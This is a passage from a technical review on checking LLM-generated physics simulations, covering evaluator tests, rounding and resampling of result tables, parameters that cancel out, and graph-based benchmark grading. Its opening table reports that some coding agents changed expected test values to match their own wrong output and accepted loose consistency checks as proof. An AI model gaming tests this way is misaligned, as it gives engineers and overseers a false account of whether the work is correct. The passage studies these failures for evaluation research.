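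| General consistency checks taken as proof | 175 | 70.3% | An agent accepted a symmetric stiffness matrix and correct rigid-body behaviour as confirmation |
| Tests share an error with the program | 71 | 28.5% | The same misreading of a material parameter shaped the program and the expected results |
| Tests or their interpretation changed to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% | An agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
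| Code changed after testing and not rechecked | 15 | 6.0% | A late revision produced negative accumulated plastic strain |
| Assertions too permissive | 11 | 4.4% | The tolerance exceeded the expected displacement, so a result of zero would have passed |

The two most common failures occurred together in 137 cases. An agent would test a simple shape, find that the results had the right general properties and submit the program. An evaluator with one table of results can fail in the same two ways, because it sees only one set of conditions and general properties are often the easiest thing to check.

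These percentages describe only failed submissions. The agents that submitted the 677 correct programs may have relied on general checks just as often, so the study does not show how much this habit raises the risk of failure. The classification is also uncertain, since the three judges assigned identical sets of categories in only 104 of the 249 cases. Still, the examples show how a wrong program can pass these checks.

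After Kimi K3 misread the material parameter, its program passed the model's own tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks, which illustrates the risk of using one language model as both generator and evaluator. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with a tool that compares the equations in simulation code with the intended ones. When a language model derived the intended equations from its own reading of the request, the tool's feedback could carry errors in that reading into the code.

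The cases of changed tests suggest asking a separate evaluator to write down the expected values before it receives the table. The evaluator cannot edit the program, but if it sees the results first, it may adjust its calculation until it matches them.

Hamdi and colleagues also tested how well 15 language models write tests without running any code. A test counted as successful only if it accepted the reference program and rejected known wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 82.6% of its tests successful on average. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing the programs themselves, with 87.1% correct, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. On two versions of the plate-bending task, it wrote a correct program in all five attempts but no successful tests. It would therefore be a mistake to choose an evaluator by how well it writes programs.

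In a smaller experiment, the researchers split the work between a coder and a tester. The tester had the task description and could run the compiled program, but could not see the source code. In one case, the coder's first version matched an exact solution for uniform deformation almost perfectly, but the tester found errors when it tried other loads and meshes. One general check was to move the whole boundary of the body by the same amount, which should move every interior point by that amount too. One point did not move as it should. The failed check led the coder to a wrong derivative, which it corrected.

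GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester got 79 of 85 submissions correct, and they got 75 correct with the roles reversed. Each submission needed the tester's approval, so the 16 incorrect submissions out of 170 were all false acceptances. Both pairings did better than either model writing programs in a single pass. But the researchers did not let either model run and revise its code in the same way when working alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from having a separate tester.

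### Turning expectations into assertions

In *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026), Mughees, Sudheerbabu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write assertions, which are conditions that a program can evaluate as true or false, for simulations whose code the tester cannot see. The simulations were packaged as functional mock-up units (FMUs), a standard format for exchanging simulation models between companies. An FMU describes the model's inputs and outputs, with their units and ranges, but often hides its equations.

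The researchers again used the oil-cooling system. From its interface description and written specification, the language model first proposed test scenarios in words, such as a sudden increase in engine load. It then turned each scenario into input values and assertions. In one scenario the load jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 after 150 s, and the assertions amount to this:

```text
oil temperature:             settles to 70 °C (± 1 °C) by 700 s
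coolant outlet temperature:  keeps rising from 150 s to 999 s
valve position:              keeps falling from 150 s to 999 s
coolant outlet flow:         stays between 0 and 50 kg/s
```

An ordinary program then runs the simulation and evaluates each line. The oil temperature requirement is strict, because a controller with the wrong target would fail it. The flow limits are so wide that they would catch only gross errors. The two middle lines test the direction of a change but not its size.

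An expectation written as code can still be wrong. In six runs without human review, an average of only 47% of the scenarios were valid, but nearly all were valid after a domain expert reviewed the proposals. Mughees and colleagues also altered the recorded outputs in 70 ways, for example by mirroring values or swapping parts of two curves. Six of the reviewed scenarios detected 47 of these changes, and the scenarios an expert wrote by hand detected 48, so each set missed about a third.

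The group later automated the review as well. In *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues (2026) had several language-model agents derive metamorphic relations from the specification, refine them and convert them into tests. A domain expert judged the relations meaningful, but over ten sessions an average of 25.9% of the tests failed on a simulation that the researchers assumed was correct, so these failures were false alarms. Some outputs moved in the expected direction but settled before they met the stated condition, and others settled outside the tolerance. A test based on a sound idea can therefore fail a correct simulation because its time limit or tolerance is wrong.

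The tests detected 56% of altered outputs. Both studies altered recorded curves rather than the simulation itself, so these rates do not measure how many real modelling mistakes the assertions would catch. A wrong heat-transfer coefficient, for instance, produces a smooth, plausible curve that may be harder to detect than a mirrored one.

### Classical numerical checks, automated

The checks above mostly concern physics. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) automates checks from numerical analysis, many of which apply before the simulation runs. One such check compares the time step with a stability limit. For the loop in the spring program, the limit is 2/5 = 0.4 s, where 5 is the coefficient of t in cos(5t). A simple calculation from the stiffness, the mass and the time step can predict that the displacements will grow without bound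 at a step of 0.5 s.

In Yang's system, a language model turns the user's request into a structured specification of the equations, boundary and starting conditions, desired outputs and tolerance. The Judge Agent then applies five tests, which cover whether the units are consistent, whether the conditions are complete, whether a stable solution exists that the chosen method can approach, the type of problem and the amount of computation required. After the run, the agent checks conservation laws, symmetry, physical limits and how closely the solution satisfies its equations.

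Yang reports silent wrong answers in 56 of 134 cases without the Judge Agent, in 8 with only the tests before the run, and in 2 with the full set of tests. Those two occurred near bifurcations, points where a system can switch between solutions. For example, a column under growing compression can buckle left or right. Both solutions satisfy the equations, so checking the results against them does not show which one the simulation should have followed.

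The 134 cases include 12 that Yang used to design the checks and 50 chosen to provoke failures. The results on the other 72, which 12 outside scientists submitted, are more telling. The system solved 89% of these problems with the Judge Agent and 53% without it. Yang, the sole author, works for the company that develops the system and discloses this as a significant conflict of interest. An independent coordinator managed the 72 problems, but replication by an unconnected group would make the result more convincing.

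An evaluator that sees only results could apply some of the checks made after the run, but it lacks the equations and solver settings needed for most of the checks made before it. Numerical checks are also poorly suited to catching parametrization errors. Yang tried 20 inputs designed to mislead the first language model, which wrote wrong equations for four of them. The Judge Agent caught all four because they had inconsistent units or physically impossible parameters. Neither check would catch a mass of 4 kg entered instead of 2 kg, because the units are right, the value is physically possible and the simulation is stable.

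### A written check or an impression?

An evaluator can read the table and give a score according to how plausible the numbers seem. It can also write its expectation as a program. For the spring, four lines are enough:

```python
from math import cos
rows = {0.00: 0.100, 0.25: 0.032, 0.50: -0.080, 0.75: -0.082, 1.00: 0.028}
for t, x in rows.items():
    assert abs(x - 0.1 * cos(5 * t)) < 0.001
```

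The computer does the arithmetic, and the check gives the same result every time. An engineer can see its formula and disagree with it. The tolerance is also visible, and here it decides a borderline case. The program with a time step of 0.01 s gives 0.029 m at 0.25 s, so it fails with a tolerance of 0.001 m but would pass with 0.005 m. A score of 7 out of 10 doesn't show which tolerance was chosen. The predefined validation methods of the Innsbruck study specify the kind of check, but an evaluator that doesn't run them as code may still have to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

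Researchers can also test a written check before relying on it by running it on one program known to be correct and several known to be wrong, as Hamdi and colleagues did. They can test an evaluator's impressions on the same programs, but a good result is a less reliable guide to how it will do on the next problem, because the evaluator may weigh the evidence differently each time.

Impressions do have one advantage over a written check, which finds only the kinds of error its writer anticipated. When Claude Haiku's script gave five of six river basins identical rainfall, checks on units, signs and plausible ranges could all have passed. A language model reading the table might still notice the repetition without looking for it. It could then write a check that no two basins share the same values, which anyone can run on the original numbers.

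## What do rounding and resampling hide?

A script simplifies a simulation's results by rounding each value to a few digits and resampling the series to keep only some of the time points. A language model can read the shorter table more easily, but the table may no longer show the difference between a correct simulation model and a wrong one.

### Why not pass on all the numbers?

Numbers take up a lot of room in a prompt. *Time2Lang* (2025), a paper on feeding sensor data to language models, reports about ten tokens per data point for Meta's LLaMA 3.2. At that rate, the 10,001 displacements from the first section's spring program would need about 100,000 tokens, and a multibody simulation produces many such series. *TSVer* (2025), a benchmark in which language models check claims against time series, tests only models that accept at least 128,000 tokens, because its series are so long when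 written as text.

Extra digits also lengthen the prompt. *SepSeq* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on series of up to 512 numbers. Its longest integer prompts were about 1,100 tokens, and its longest decimal prompts were about 3,600.

Whether one more digit adds a token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama versions have tokens for groups of up to three digits. Llama 3.1 forms these groups from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0, an example from *Broken Tokens?* (2025). By the same rule, the decimals of 0.0839 become 083 and 9. With this tokenizer, rounding to 0.084 saves a token, but rounding further to 0.08 saves no more.

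Splitting a number into many tokens may also make it harder for a model to use. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic problems in 21 numeral scripts and found that accuracy fell as the number of tokens per digit rose. Most of these scripts are rare in training data, so the result is only indirect evidence about long decimals in ordinary digits.

### How well do language models read and calculate?

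Sun and colleagues tested nine language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ten kinds of task, such as finding the largest number in a series or answering questions about stock prices. Average accuracy was 51.6%, and on the synthetic tasks it dropped sharply as the series grew longer. The researchers attribute this to how the models distribute attention, the weight given to each part of the text. The weights add up to one, so each number gets less weight as the number of similar numbers grows. Replacing the usual separator with a line break after every 16 numbers raised average accuracy to 69.9%. A results table with one time point per line already has such breaks.

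The researchers also had two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B copy series of three-decimal numbers exactly, with 50 series in each range of lengths:

| Numbers in the series | Copied without error, standard version | Copied without error, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| 2–32 | 100% | 100% |
| 33–128 | 100% | 72% |
| 129–256 | 100% | 32% |
| 257–512 | 14% | 0% |
| 513–1,024 | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator that writes its check as a program may first have to copy the table into the program, so how well it copies matters. In a smaller comparison by Sun and colleagues, writing code still raised accuracy from 53% to 79%, and to 84% with the extra line breaks. Letting the program read the results from a file is safer still.

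Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* that language models made no errors when comparing two numbers in the same format. When one number was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² against 580, GPT-4.1 chose the larger one in 94% of cases, but seven small open-weight models did so in only 50 to 70%, where guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier trained on the small models' internal activations was right more than 90% of the time, so the activations contained information that the models' answers often didn't reflect. Simulation software often switches to scientific notation for small values, but a script can easily convert them to decimal notation before the evaluator reads the table.

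A language model's accuracy at arithmetic without tools depends heavily on how long it is allowed to reason. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave eight leading models 500 problems of each of nine kinds and told them not to use a calculator. Nearly all could sort up to five numbers or find the largest. With long reasoning, using about 8,700 tokens per problem, GPT-5 multiplied correctly to 15 significant digits in 97.8% of cases, but with minimal reasoning it did so in only 14.2%. For standard deviations, the figures were 34.4% and 3.8%.

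An evaluator rarely needs 15 digits. When GPT-5 multiplied numbers with minimal reasoning, its average score corresponded to four or five correct leading digits, which would be enough for most results tables. But the tests did not include cosines, which an evaluator needs to check an oscillation. Language models have also improved since those tests, and *Close enough?* (2026) notes that commercial ones now often use tools for larger calculations, although they still make mistakes.

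This suggests that a shorter table should help, and a few experiments have tested the idea more directly. Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, had four language models find unusual stretches in a series. Shortening the series from 1,000 to 300 steps consistently improved the results, even though it removed information. *BEDTime* (2025), a benchmark on describing time series, tested the reverse by adding interpolated points. Text-only models became less accurate, although the longer series had the same shape.

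Rounding improved a language model's predictions in one forecasting experiment. Fakhari and Safayani (2026), in *PRICE*, gave a small Llama model 96 hourly Bitcoin prices and had it predict the next eight. The average error was 4.23% with prices such as 54504.0606666667 and 3.01% with prices rounded to whole dollars. Rescaling the prices to a standard range raised the error to 9.43%, which is a reason to keep values in their physical units. The experiment used one small model and one kind of data, and it tested forecasting rather than judging a simulation.

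### Rounding: when two springs look alike

Rounding to *d* decimals moves a value by at most half of 10⁻ᵈ, so it can make two values identical only if they differ by no more than 10⁻ᵈ. With two decimals, that limit is 0.01. A smaller difference survives if the two values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as when 0.0849 becomes 0.08 and 0.0851 becomes 0.09.

Take a mass of 1 kg on a spring of 100 N/m, without friction, released at rest from 0.1 m. Its displacement is 0.1 · cos(10t) and its period is 0.628 s. Suppose the generator enters 102 N/m instead of 100. These are the displacements in metres at whole seconds:

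| Time (s) | 100 N/m | 102 N/m | Both rounded to two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.0839 | −0.0781 | −0.08 and −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.0408 | 0.0220 | 0.04 and 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.0154 | 0.0438 | 0.02 and 0.04 |
| 4 | −0.0667 | −0.0904 | −0.07 and −0.09 |
| 5 | 0.0965 | 0.0973 | 0.10 and 0.10 |

After 1 s, the values for the two springs both round to −0.08 at two decimals, but a third decimal shows −0.084 and −0.078. Waiting another second also separates them, because the stiffer spring oscillates about 1% faster and its lead grows with time.

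Later rows don't always show the error more clearly, though. At 5 s the rounded positions agree again, and they differ by only one in the third decimal place. The mass on the correct spring is about to reach its turning point, while the mass on the stiffer spring has just passed it. They are in nearly the same place but moving in opposite directions, with velocities of 0.26 and −0.23 m/s. If the table had a velocity column, this row would show the error most clearly.

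Several rounded rows together can determine the stiffness more precisely than a single row. The value −0.08 at 1 s fits any stiffness between 99.6 and 103.0 N/m, as well as any between 75.7 and 78.7 N/m. Near the correct value, only stiffnesses from about 99.97 to 100.6 N/m fit all six rounded rows. An evaluator that calculates every row from the formula could therefore detect a 1% error in a table with two decimals. An evaluator that only checks whether the numbers look plausible would probably accept the 102 N/m spring even if the table had four decimals.

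Rounding is harder to make up for in systems without a formula. *Univariate to Multivariate* (2025) describes a forecasting system that limits its inputs to two decimals to save tokens, and warns that this may hide subtle variations where they matter.

### Resampling: slow motion that isn't there

A series sampled at intervals of Δt cannot represent frequencies above 1/(2Δt). Faster oscillations appear in the table as slower ones, an effect called aliasing.

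The 100 N/m spring oscillates 1.59 times per second, so the time points have to be less than 0.314 s apart to capture its motion. The rows in the table above are a full second apart. The smoothest curve through them is a slow oscillation with a period of 2.45 s, which is how the mass would move on a spring of 6.59 N/m. That spring gives the same values in all six rows, to two decimals, so an evaluator that compares each row with the formula would accept a stiffness 15 times too low. An extra row at 0.3 s would distinguish the two springs, because the displacement there is −0.099 m with the correct spring and 0.072 m with the soft one.

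The most misleading interval is a full period. With a row every 0.628 s, the correct program prints 0.100 m in every row, so the mass appears to stand still, like a wheel under a strobe light. An evaluator might conclude that the generator failed to connect the spring to the mass or to release it. The program with 102 N/m appears to move very slowly. After ten intervals its displacement has dropped to 0.083 m, as if one swing took more than a minute. A reader who knows about the strobe effect can use this as a sensitive test of the stiffness, but to other readers both tables look wrong, and the correct program's table looks slightly worse.

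Resampling can also miss short events. Suppose a stop with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m is placed at the relaxed position. The mass hits it at 1 m/s and bounces back after about 0.01 s. In a table with a row every 0.1 s, all three impacts in the first second fall between rows. A column of contact forces would contain only zeros, although the force peaks at about 316 N, more than 30 times the strongest pull of the spring. Two extra rows with the largest and smallest value of each quantity over the whole run would show this peak.

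### When a correct simulation looks wrong

Simplification can also cause false alarms. The energy check from the previous section, for instance, becomes unreliable if the evaluator recalculates the energy from rounded values. For this spring, the total should stay at 0.5 J. With positions and velocities rounded to two decimals, the correct program appears to behave like this:

| Time (s) | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Recalculated energy (J) |
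|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | −0.08 | 0.54 | 0.466 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.91 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.510 |
| 4 | −0.07 | −0.75 | 0.526 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.534 |

From 1 s onwards, the energy seems to rise in every row, by 15% in total. An unstable time integration would look just like this, so a careful evaluator might reject the program. With three decimals, the recalculated energy stays between 0.495 and 0.502 J.

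Most of the error comes from rounding the position. Near the turning points, shifting the position by 0.005 m changes the spring energy by 100 · 0.1 · 0.005 = 0.05 J, a tenth of the total. Rounding the velocity adds at most 0.005 J. An evaluator that works this out first can ignore deviations of up to about 0.05 J. A better solution is to have a script calculate the energy from the unrounded results, using the mass and stiffness from the problem statement, and add it to the table as a column.

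Velocities estimated from rounded positions are even less reliable. If the positions have two decimals and the rows are 0.01 s apart, the estimate can be off by up to 1 m/s, which is the mass's top speed. With rows 0.1 s apart, the error is at most 0.1 m/s. Adding time points without adding digits therefore makes this check less reliable.

Some scripts replace each interval by its mean instead of picking single rows, which can also mislead an evaluator. Averaging over 0.2 s would reduce the spring's amplitude from 0.100 to 0.084 m, and an evaluator might reasonably suspect a wrong starting position.

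Language models raise many false alarms when they judge shortened results. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gave eight open-weight models four descriptions of the same physical system: code, equations, a text and numerical results cut to ten time points. The models had to decide whether all four agreed. They reported a disagreement in 47% of the cases where there was none. When the error was in the code, the equations or the text and the models picked the wrong description as its source, they most often picked the numerical results.

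It is unclear how much the shortening contributed, because Berman and colleagues always used ten time points. Their tables also lacked units and time steps, so the models could hardly have checked the values by calculation. Even after resampling, the typical prompt was about 9,000 tokens long, because some simulations computed a value at every point of a two-dimensional grid. For such simulations, a script has to reduce the number of grid points as well as time points.

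### Choosing digits and time points

No published study seems to have measured how an evaluator's verdicts on simulation models change with the number of digits or time points. Until one does, the best way to choose those numbers is to calculate them from the smallest error the evaluator should catch.

For the spring, a small relative error *e* in the stiffness changes the frequency by half as much. During the first few seconds, the displacement is then off by at most about

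amplitude · 10 · t · e/2

where 10 is the coefficient of t in the cosine. For an error of 2% this comes to 0.01 m after 1 s and 0.05 m after 5 s. For an error of 0.2% it is a tenth of that. A difference larger than 10⁻ᵈ always survives rounding, so two decimals are enough to catch the 2% error in a run of several seconds, provided that some rows fall at suitable times. Catching it at 1 s, where the actual difference is 0.0058 m, takes three.

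Rows are most useful at times when the mass passes the relaxed position, because it moves fastest there and a small lead makes the largest difference. The same lead is almost invisible near the turning points. In a system without a formula, nobody knows the useful times in advance, but uneven spacing makes it unlikely that every row falls at a bad time. It also prevents the strobe effect. To recognise the shape of the motion, the evaluator needs more rows, perhaps ten per period. That would be about 80 rows for 5 s of the spring's motion, a length at which the standard version of Qwen3-30B-A3B still copied every series correctly.

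The useful number of digits also has an upper limit. Two correct programs can give slightly different results because they use different solvers or time steps. *ModiGen* (2025), which compares generated Modelica components with reference solutions, therefore sets its tolerance well above such differences but low enough to catch wrong behaviour. In a results table, a third decimal can likewise cause a false alarm if the time step alone shifts a displacement by 0.003 m, as in the first section's spring program.

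A fixed number of decimals does not suit every quantity. If a beam bends by 0.4 mm, its deflection rounds to 0.000 m at three decimals, and so does that of a beam twice as stiff. Choosing a suitable unit for each column solves this without scientific notation. For example, the two springs' displacements after 1 s can be given in whole millimetres, as −84 and −78.

A script can test the choice of digits and time points before any evaluator reads the table. It changes one parameter of the program by the smallest error of interest, reruns it, simplifies both sets of results in the same way and compares them. If the two tables are identical, no evaluator could tell the programs apart, and the table needs more digits or different time points. For some parameters, though, the results are identical even at full precision, so no choice of digits or time points will help.

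## Which errors never show in the results?

A simulation model has an output-equivalent error when it differs from the system in the problem statement but reports the same results as a correct model. More digits or more time points would not reveal the error, so this problem is separate from the losses caused by rounding and resampling.

Whether a mistake leaves the output unchanged depends on what the program reports. For example, a wrong mass may be obvious if the program reports forces but undetectable if it reports only positions.

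### Masses and stiffnesses that cancel

In free fall without air resistance, gravity pulls on a mass m with the force m · g. The acceleration is that force divided by the mass:

a = m · g / m = g

The flying mass point from the second section has a mass of 10 kg, but a program that uses 1 kg puts it at the same place after 1 s, (5.000, −3.905) m, because the mass cancels out of the equations of motion. A kinetic energy column would expose the error, with 513 J at that time for the correct program and 51 J for the wrong one. An extra run with a horizontal force of 10 N would also expose it, since the force moves a 10 kg mass an additional 0.5 m in the first second and a 1 kg mass an additional 5 m. Air resistance would reveal the error too, but only if the problem statement gives it as a force. If the statement gives a deceleration, as in the falling-body example of the third section, the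 mass cancels again.

An undamped spring pulls a mass back with the force k · x, so the acceleration is −(k/m) · x, and only the ratio k/m affects the motion. The first section's spring program has a mass of 2 kg and a stiffness of 50 N/m. If the generator doubles both, the ratio stays at 25 and every displacement stays the same. Hanging the mass from the spring doesn't help, because the sag under gravity, m · g/k, depends on the same ratio. A fixed force of 10 N does help, because it stretches the spring by 10/k, whatever the mass:

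| Quantity | 2 kg, 50 N/m | 4 kg, 100 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement at 0.25 s | 0.032 m | 0.032 m |
| Period | 1.26 s | 1.26 s |
| Sag under gravity | 0.392 m | 0.392 m |
| Stretch under a fixed force of 10 N | 0.200 m | 0.100 m |
| Spring force at the start | 5 N | 10 N |
| Energy at the start | 0.25 J | 0.50 J |

A generator can easily make a unit error that doesn't show in the motion. Suppose the problem statement specifies a mass of 2 t and a stiffness of 50 kN/m, and the generator enters 2 kg and 50 N/m. Both values are too small by a factor of 1,000, but the motion is still correct.

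A damper usually reveals the error. With a damping coefficient of 2 N·s/m, the swings of the 2 kg mass shrink to 61% of their initial size after one second, and those of the 4 kg mass to 78%. But if the generator also doubles the damping, the two programs produce the same motion again. In general, multiplying every mass, stiffness and damping coefficient by the same factor leaves the motion unchanged as long as no force has a fixed size in newtons.

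### Parameters that the run never uses

Suppose the problem statement adds a stop on the wall side of the table, 0.15 m from the relaxed position, with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m. The generator writes 1,000 N/m instead. The mass starts at 0.1 m and swings between 0.1 and −0.1 m, so it never reaches the stop, and the wrong stiffness doesn't affect any result.

Unlike in the first two cases, no force or energy from this run would expose the error. A column for the contact force would contain only zeros in both programs, though a reader could at least see from it that the run never tested the stop. To expose the error, someone has to print the stiffness or change the starting position. If the mass starts at 0.2 m, it turns back at −0.153 m with a peak contact force of 288 N when the stop is correct, and at −0.173 m with a peak of 23 N when the stop is too soft.

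The results also don't show an error in a load that begins after the run ends, or in the friction coefficient of a surface that nothing slides on.

In software testing, a fault becomes visible only if the program executes the faulty code, the fault corrupts an intermediate value, and the corrupted value reaches the output. With the untouched stop, the contact force is zero with or without the fault, so no value is corrupted. In free fall, the gravitational force is wrong, at 9.81 N instead of 98.1 N, but dividing by the same wrong mass removes the error before it reaches the position.

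*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an error that a later step can hide. A program should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3, and the next line takes the remainder after division by 4. For an input of 5, the correct intermediate value is 7 and the faulty one is 15, but both leave a remainder of 3. An input of 4 reveals the mistake, because 6 leaves a remainder of 2 and 12 leaves 0.

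They also measured how often this happens with real faults. They found no cases in 258,372 executions of single methods, which are small units of a program. In a whole program, a tool that shrinks JavaScript files, the error disappeared before reaching the output in 60 of 528 executions (11.4%). A single bug accounted for 41 of the 60, so the rate is not a good estimate for other programs, let alone for simulations. But their advice to check intermediate steps when testing a whole system also applies to simulations, where forces and energies are the obvious quantities to check.

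### How to find out what a table cannot check

Researchers in other fields face the same problem when they estimate parameters from measurements. They call a parameter structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine it. *Think before you fit* (2025), on models in systems biology, describes the opposite case, in which different parameter sets produce identical outputs, so even unlimited, noise-free data could not distinguish them. Sometimes the data still determine a combination of parameters, as *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries* (2026) points out. For the undamped spring, that combination is k/m.

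A simple test is to change one parameter slightly, rerun the program and compare the tables. If they are identical, as with the stop, the table contains no evidence about that parameter. But this test misses the mass and the stiffness of the spring, because each of them affects the displacement when it changes alone. These are the changes in millimetres:

| Time (s) | Stiffness +1% | Mass +1% | Both +1% |
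|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.59 | +0.59 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.74 | +0.75 | 0 |
| 0.75 | +1.08 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 1.00 | +2.38 | −2.39 | 0 |

The changes in the first two columns are almost equal and opposite, so an error in one parameter can cancel out the effect of an error in the other. A person can spot this by eye with two parameters, but with fifty it takes a matrix calculation that searches for combinations of columns that add up to zero.

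Robotics engineers use calculations of this kind to find which masses and inertias they can determine from a robot's movements. A rigid body has ten inertial parameters: its mass, three for the position of its centre of mass and six for its resistance to rotation. In *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification*, Wensing, Niemeyer and Slotine (2017) explain why some of these can never be determined separately. If a hinge connects two bodies, a thin rod along the hinge axis could belong to either of them without changing the dynamics. If a sliding joint connects them, they always rotate together, so only the sum of their rotational inertias affects the motion.

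Other parameters affect some motions but not the one in the experiment. Engineers say the experiment does not "excite" these parameters. For example, the slider in a slider-crank mechanism moves back and forth without rotating, so a generator can give it the rotational inertia of a sphere instead of a block without changing the motion or any force along it.

Wensing and colleagues assume that engineers measure joint torques as well as motion. A results table that lists only positions contains less information, so an evaluator can't even tell from it whether every mass, stiffness and damping coefficient is too small by the same factor.

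### Does an invisible error matter?

An output-equivalent error does no harm for the reported run. Someone who only wants to know where the mass is after 1 s gets the right answer from the program with 4 kg and 100 N/m. An evaluator that accepts this program has judged the reported numbers correctly, and it could not do better from those numbers alone.

The error matters as soon as someone uses the simulation model for anything else. In the example with the lost unit prefixes, the initial spring force is 5,000 N, but the program would give 5 N. If an engineer found that the motion matched the problem statement and then used the program to size the wall bracket, the bracket would be far too weak.

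Changing the design can also reveal the error. Adding a 1 kg payload to the 2 kg mass lengthens the period from 1.26 to 1.54 s. In the program with 4 kg and 100 N/m, the same payload lengthens it to only 1.40 s. The program's comparison of the designs with and without the payload would therefore be wrong, even though the first table looked right.

An error that doesn't show in a simulation's results can still cause failures when the simulation is reused. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) warns that faults without visible effects lead people to overestimate a program's reliability, and that unrelated later changes to the code may expose these faults. A loan-processing simulator described by Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, reproduced all recorded history but failed when a question involved changing an input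 that had never varied. The Innsbruck group's earlier proposal to store accepted simulation models in a knowledge base would have the same weakness, because an error that was harmless in the original run could spread to every later use.

Requesting the spring force and total energy in the problem statement, as well as the motion, can reduce the risk. Errors in mass and stiffness that leave the motion unchanged would then show up as wrong values. Detecting an error in a stop that the mass never touches would still require a second run.

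### Comparing the simulation models themselves

The Innsbruck group's self-validation study compared the generated simulations with the experts' solutions only by their outputs. The group's later benchmark, MecEng, covers 84 tasks and 34 language models and also compares how the generated and expert simulation models are built. To do this, Gerstmayr and colleagues turn each simulation model into a graph, a set of points joined by lines.

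In Exudyn, a simulation model consists of items such as bodies, springs, markers and loads, and the items refer to each other. Each item becomes a point of the graph, and each reference becomes a line. For the mass on the spring, the graph contains roughly the following:

```text
coordinates                    start at 0.1 m
mass point (2 kg)              uses the coordinates
marker A                       refers to the mass point
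marker B                       refers to the ground
spring (50 N/m)                refers to markers A and B
```

The order in which the generator created the items doesn't matter, because the graph records only what refers to what. The comparison then has three steps, and a failure at one step ends it:

1. Count the items and the references. A missing spring changes the count.
2. Check whether the two graphs have the same structure. This means pairing every item in one graph with an item of the same type in the other so that all the references match. Mathematicians call such a pairing an isomorphism. A spring attached to the wrong body fails here.
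3. Compare the values attached to the paired items, such as masses, stiffnesses and starting positions.

The program with 4 kg and 100 N/m passes the first two steps and fails the third, with one mismatch for the mass and one for the stiffness. The soft stop also fails the third step, even though the mass never touches the stop.

The published success rates give a rough idea of how often the two ways of grading give different results. Gerstmayr and colleagues gave each language model 1,000 rigid-body tasks. Of the programs written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 961 reproduced the expert's motion, 932 matched the expert's graph, and 914 passed every check, so between 29 and 47 got the motion right with a different graph. Some of these may contain output-equivalent errors, and others may be correct programs that build the same system from different components, but the rates don't show how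 many there were of each.

For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B the order was reversed, with 831 matches in motion and 835 in the graph. At least four programs therefore had the expert's structure and values but failed the motion comparison. The generator may have listed the bodies in a different order, so that the comparison subtracted one body's position from another's.

Masses and inertias are the values most likely to cancel, and errors in them are not rare. Five open-weight language models made such errors in an average of about 41 of their 1,000 programs without extended reasoning, and in about 10 with it, usually because they chose the wrong body shape.

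MecEng also contains flexible parts, for which the researchers compare mass, mesh, material and natural frequencies. The mass must agree within 1%, the first three frequencies must agree within 5%, and the material values must match exactly. Like the period of the spring, a part's natural frequencies depend on a ratio, in this case of stiffness to density, so doubling both the material's elastic modulus and its density leaves them unchanged. The frequency check alone would miss that error, but the mass and material checks catch it.

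Graph comparison also misses some errors. An engineer can define a load as a Python function of time, and graph comparison skips these functions, so a mistake in one can show up only in the motion. If the function is wrong only for times after the run ends, the program passes both checks.

### The wrong mass in free fall

Möltner and colleagues use the same kind of comparison in their study of language models that build simulation models from sketches. To count as a success, a program has to run, match the expert's structure, match the expert's values and reproduce the expert's motion, in that order. A program that gives a free-falling body the wrong mass fails the third check, even though the motion is right.

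Two values a and b agree if

|a − b| ≤ 0.000001 + 0.0001 · max(|a|, |b|)

The limit on values allows a difference of about 1 g for a mass of 10 kg. It accepts 0.866 for the sine of 60°, which is off by 0.003%, but not 0.87. It also rejects gravity of 9.80 instead of 9.81 m/s², although that program's motion stays within the tolerance of 0.1. The looser limit on motion keeps small deviations in a long trajectory from failing a correct program, while the stricter limit on values catches wrong numbers even when their effect is small.

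Some items can be paired in more than one valid way, such as a chain of identical pendulums, which can be paired starting from either end. The researchers search up to 1,000 pairings for the one with the fewest wrong values. They skip this search for graphs with more than 150 items, which in their benchmark affects only a large bridge made of beams. The bridge is judged only by its motion, so an error that doesn't change the motion would still go unnoticed.

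When structure and values agreed, the motion almost always agreed too, because both programs use the same solver with the same settings. The exceptions made up less than 0.2% of all runs, and all of them were correct models of another bridge whose mass points were numbered differently from the expert's. Comparing the motion therefore adds little after comparing the simulation models themselves, whereas comparing values catches errors that don't show in the motion.

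None of this is available in self-validation, because both benchmarks need an expert's simulation model for comparison. But their grading shows what an evaluator's verdict must include to count as a judgement on the simulation model rather than on one set of results.

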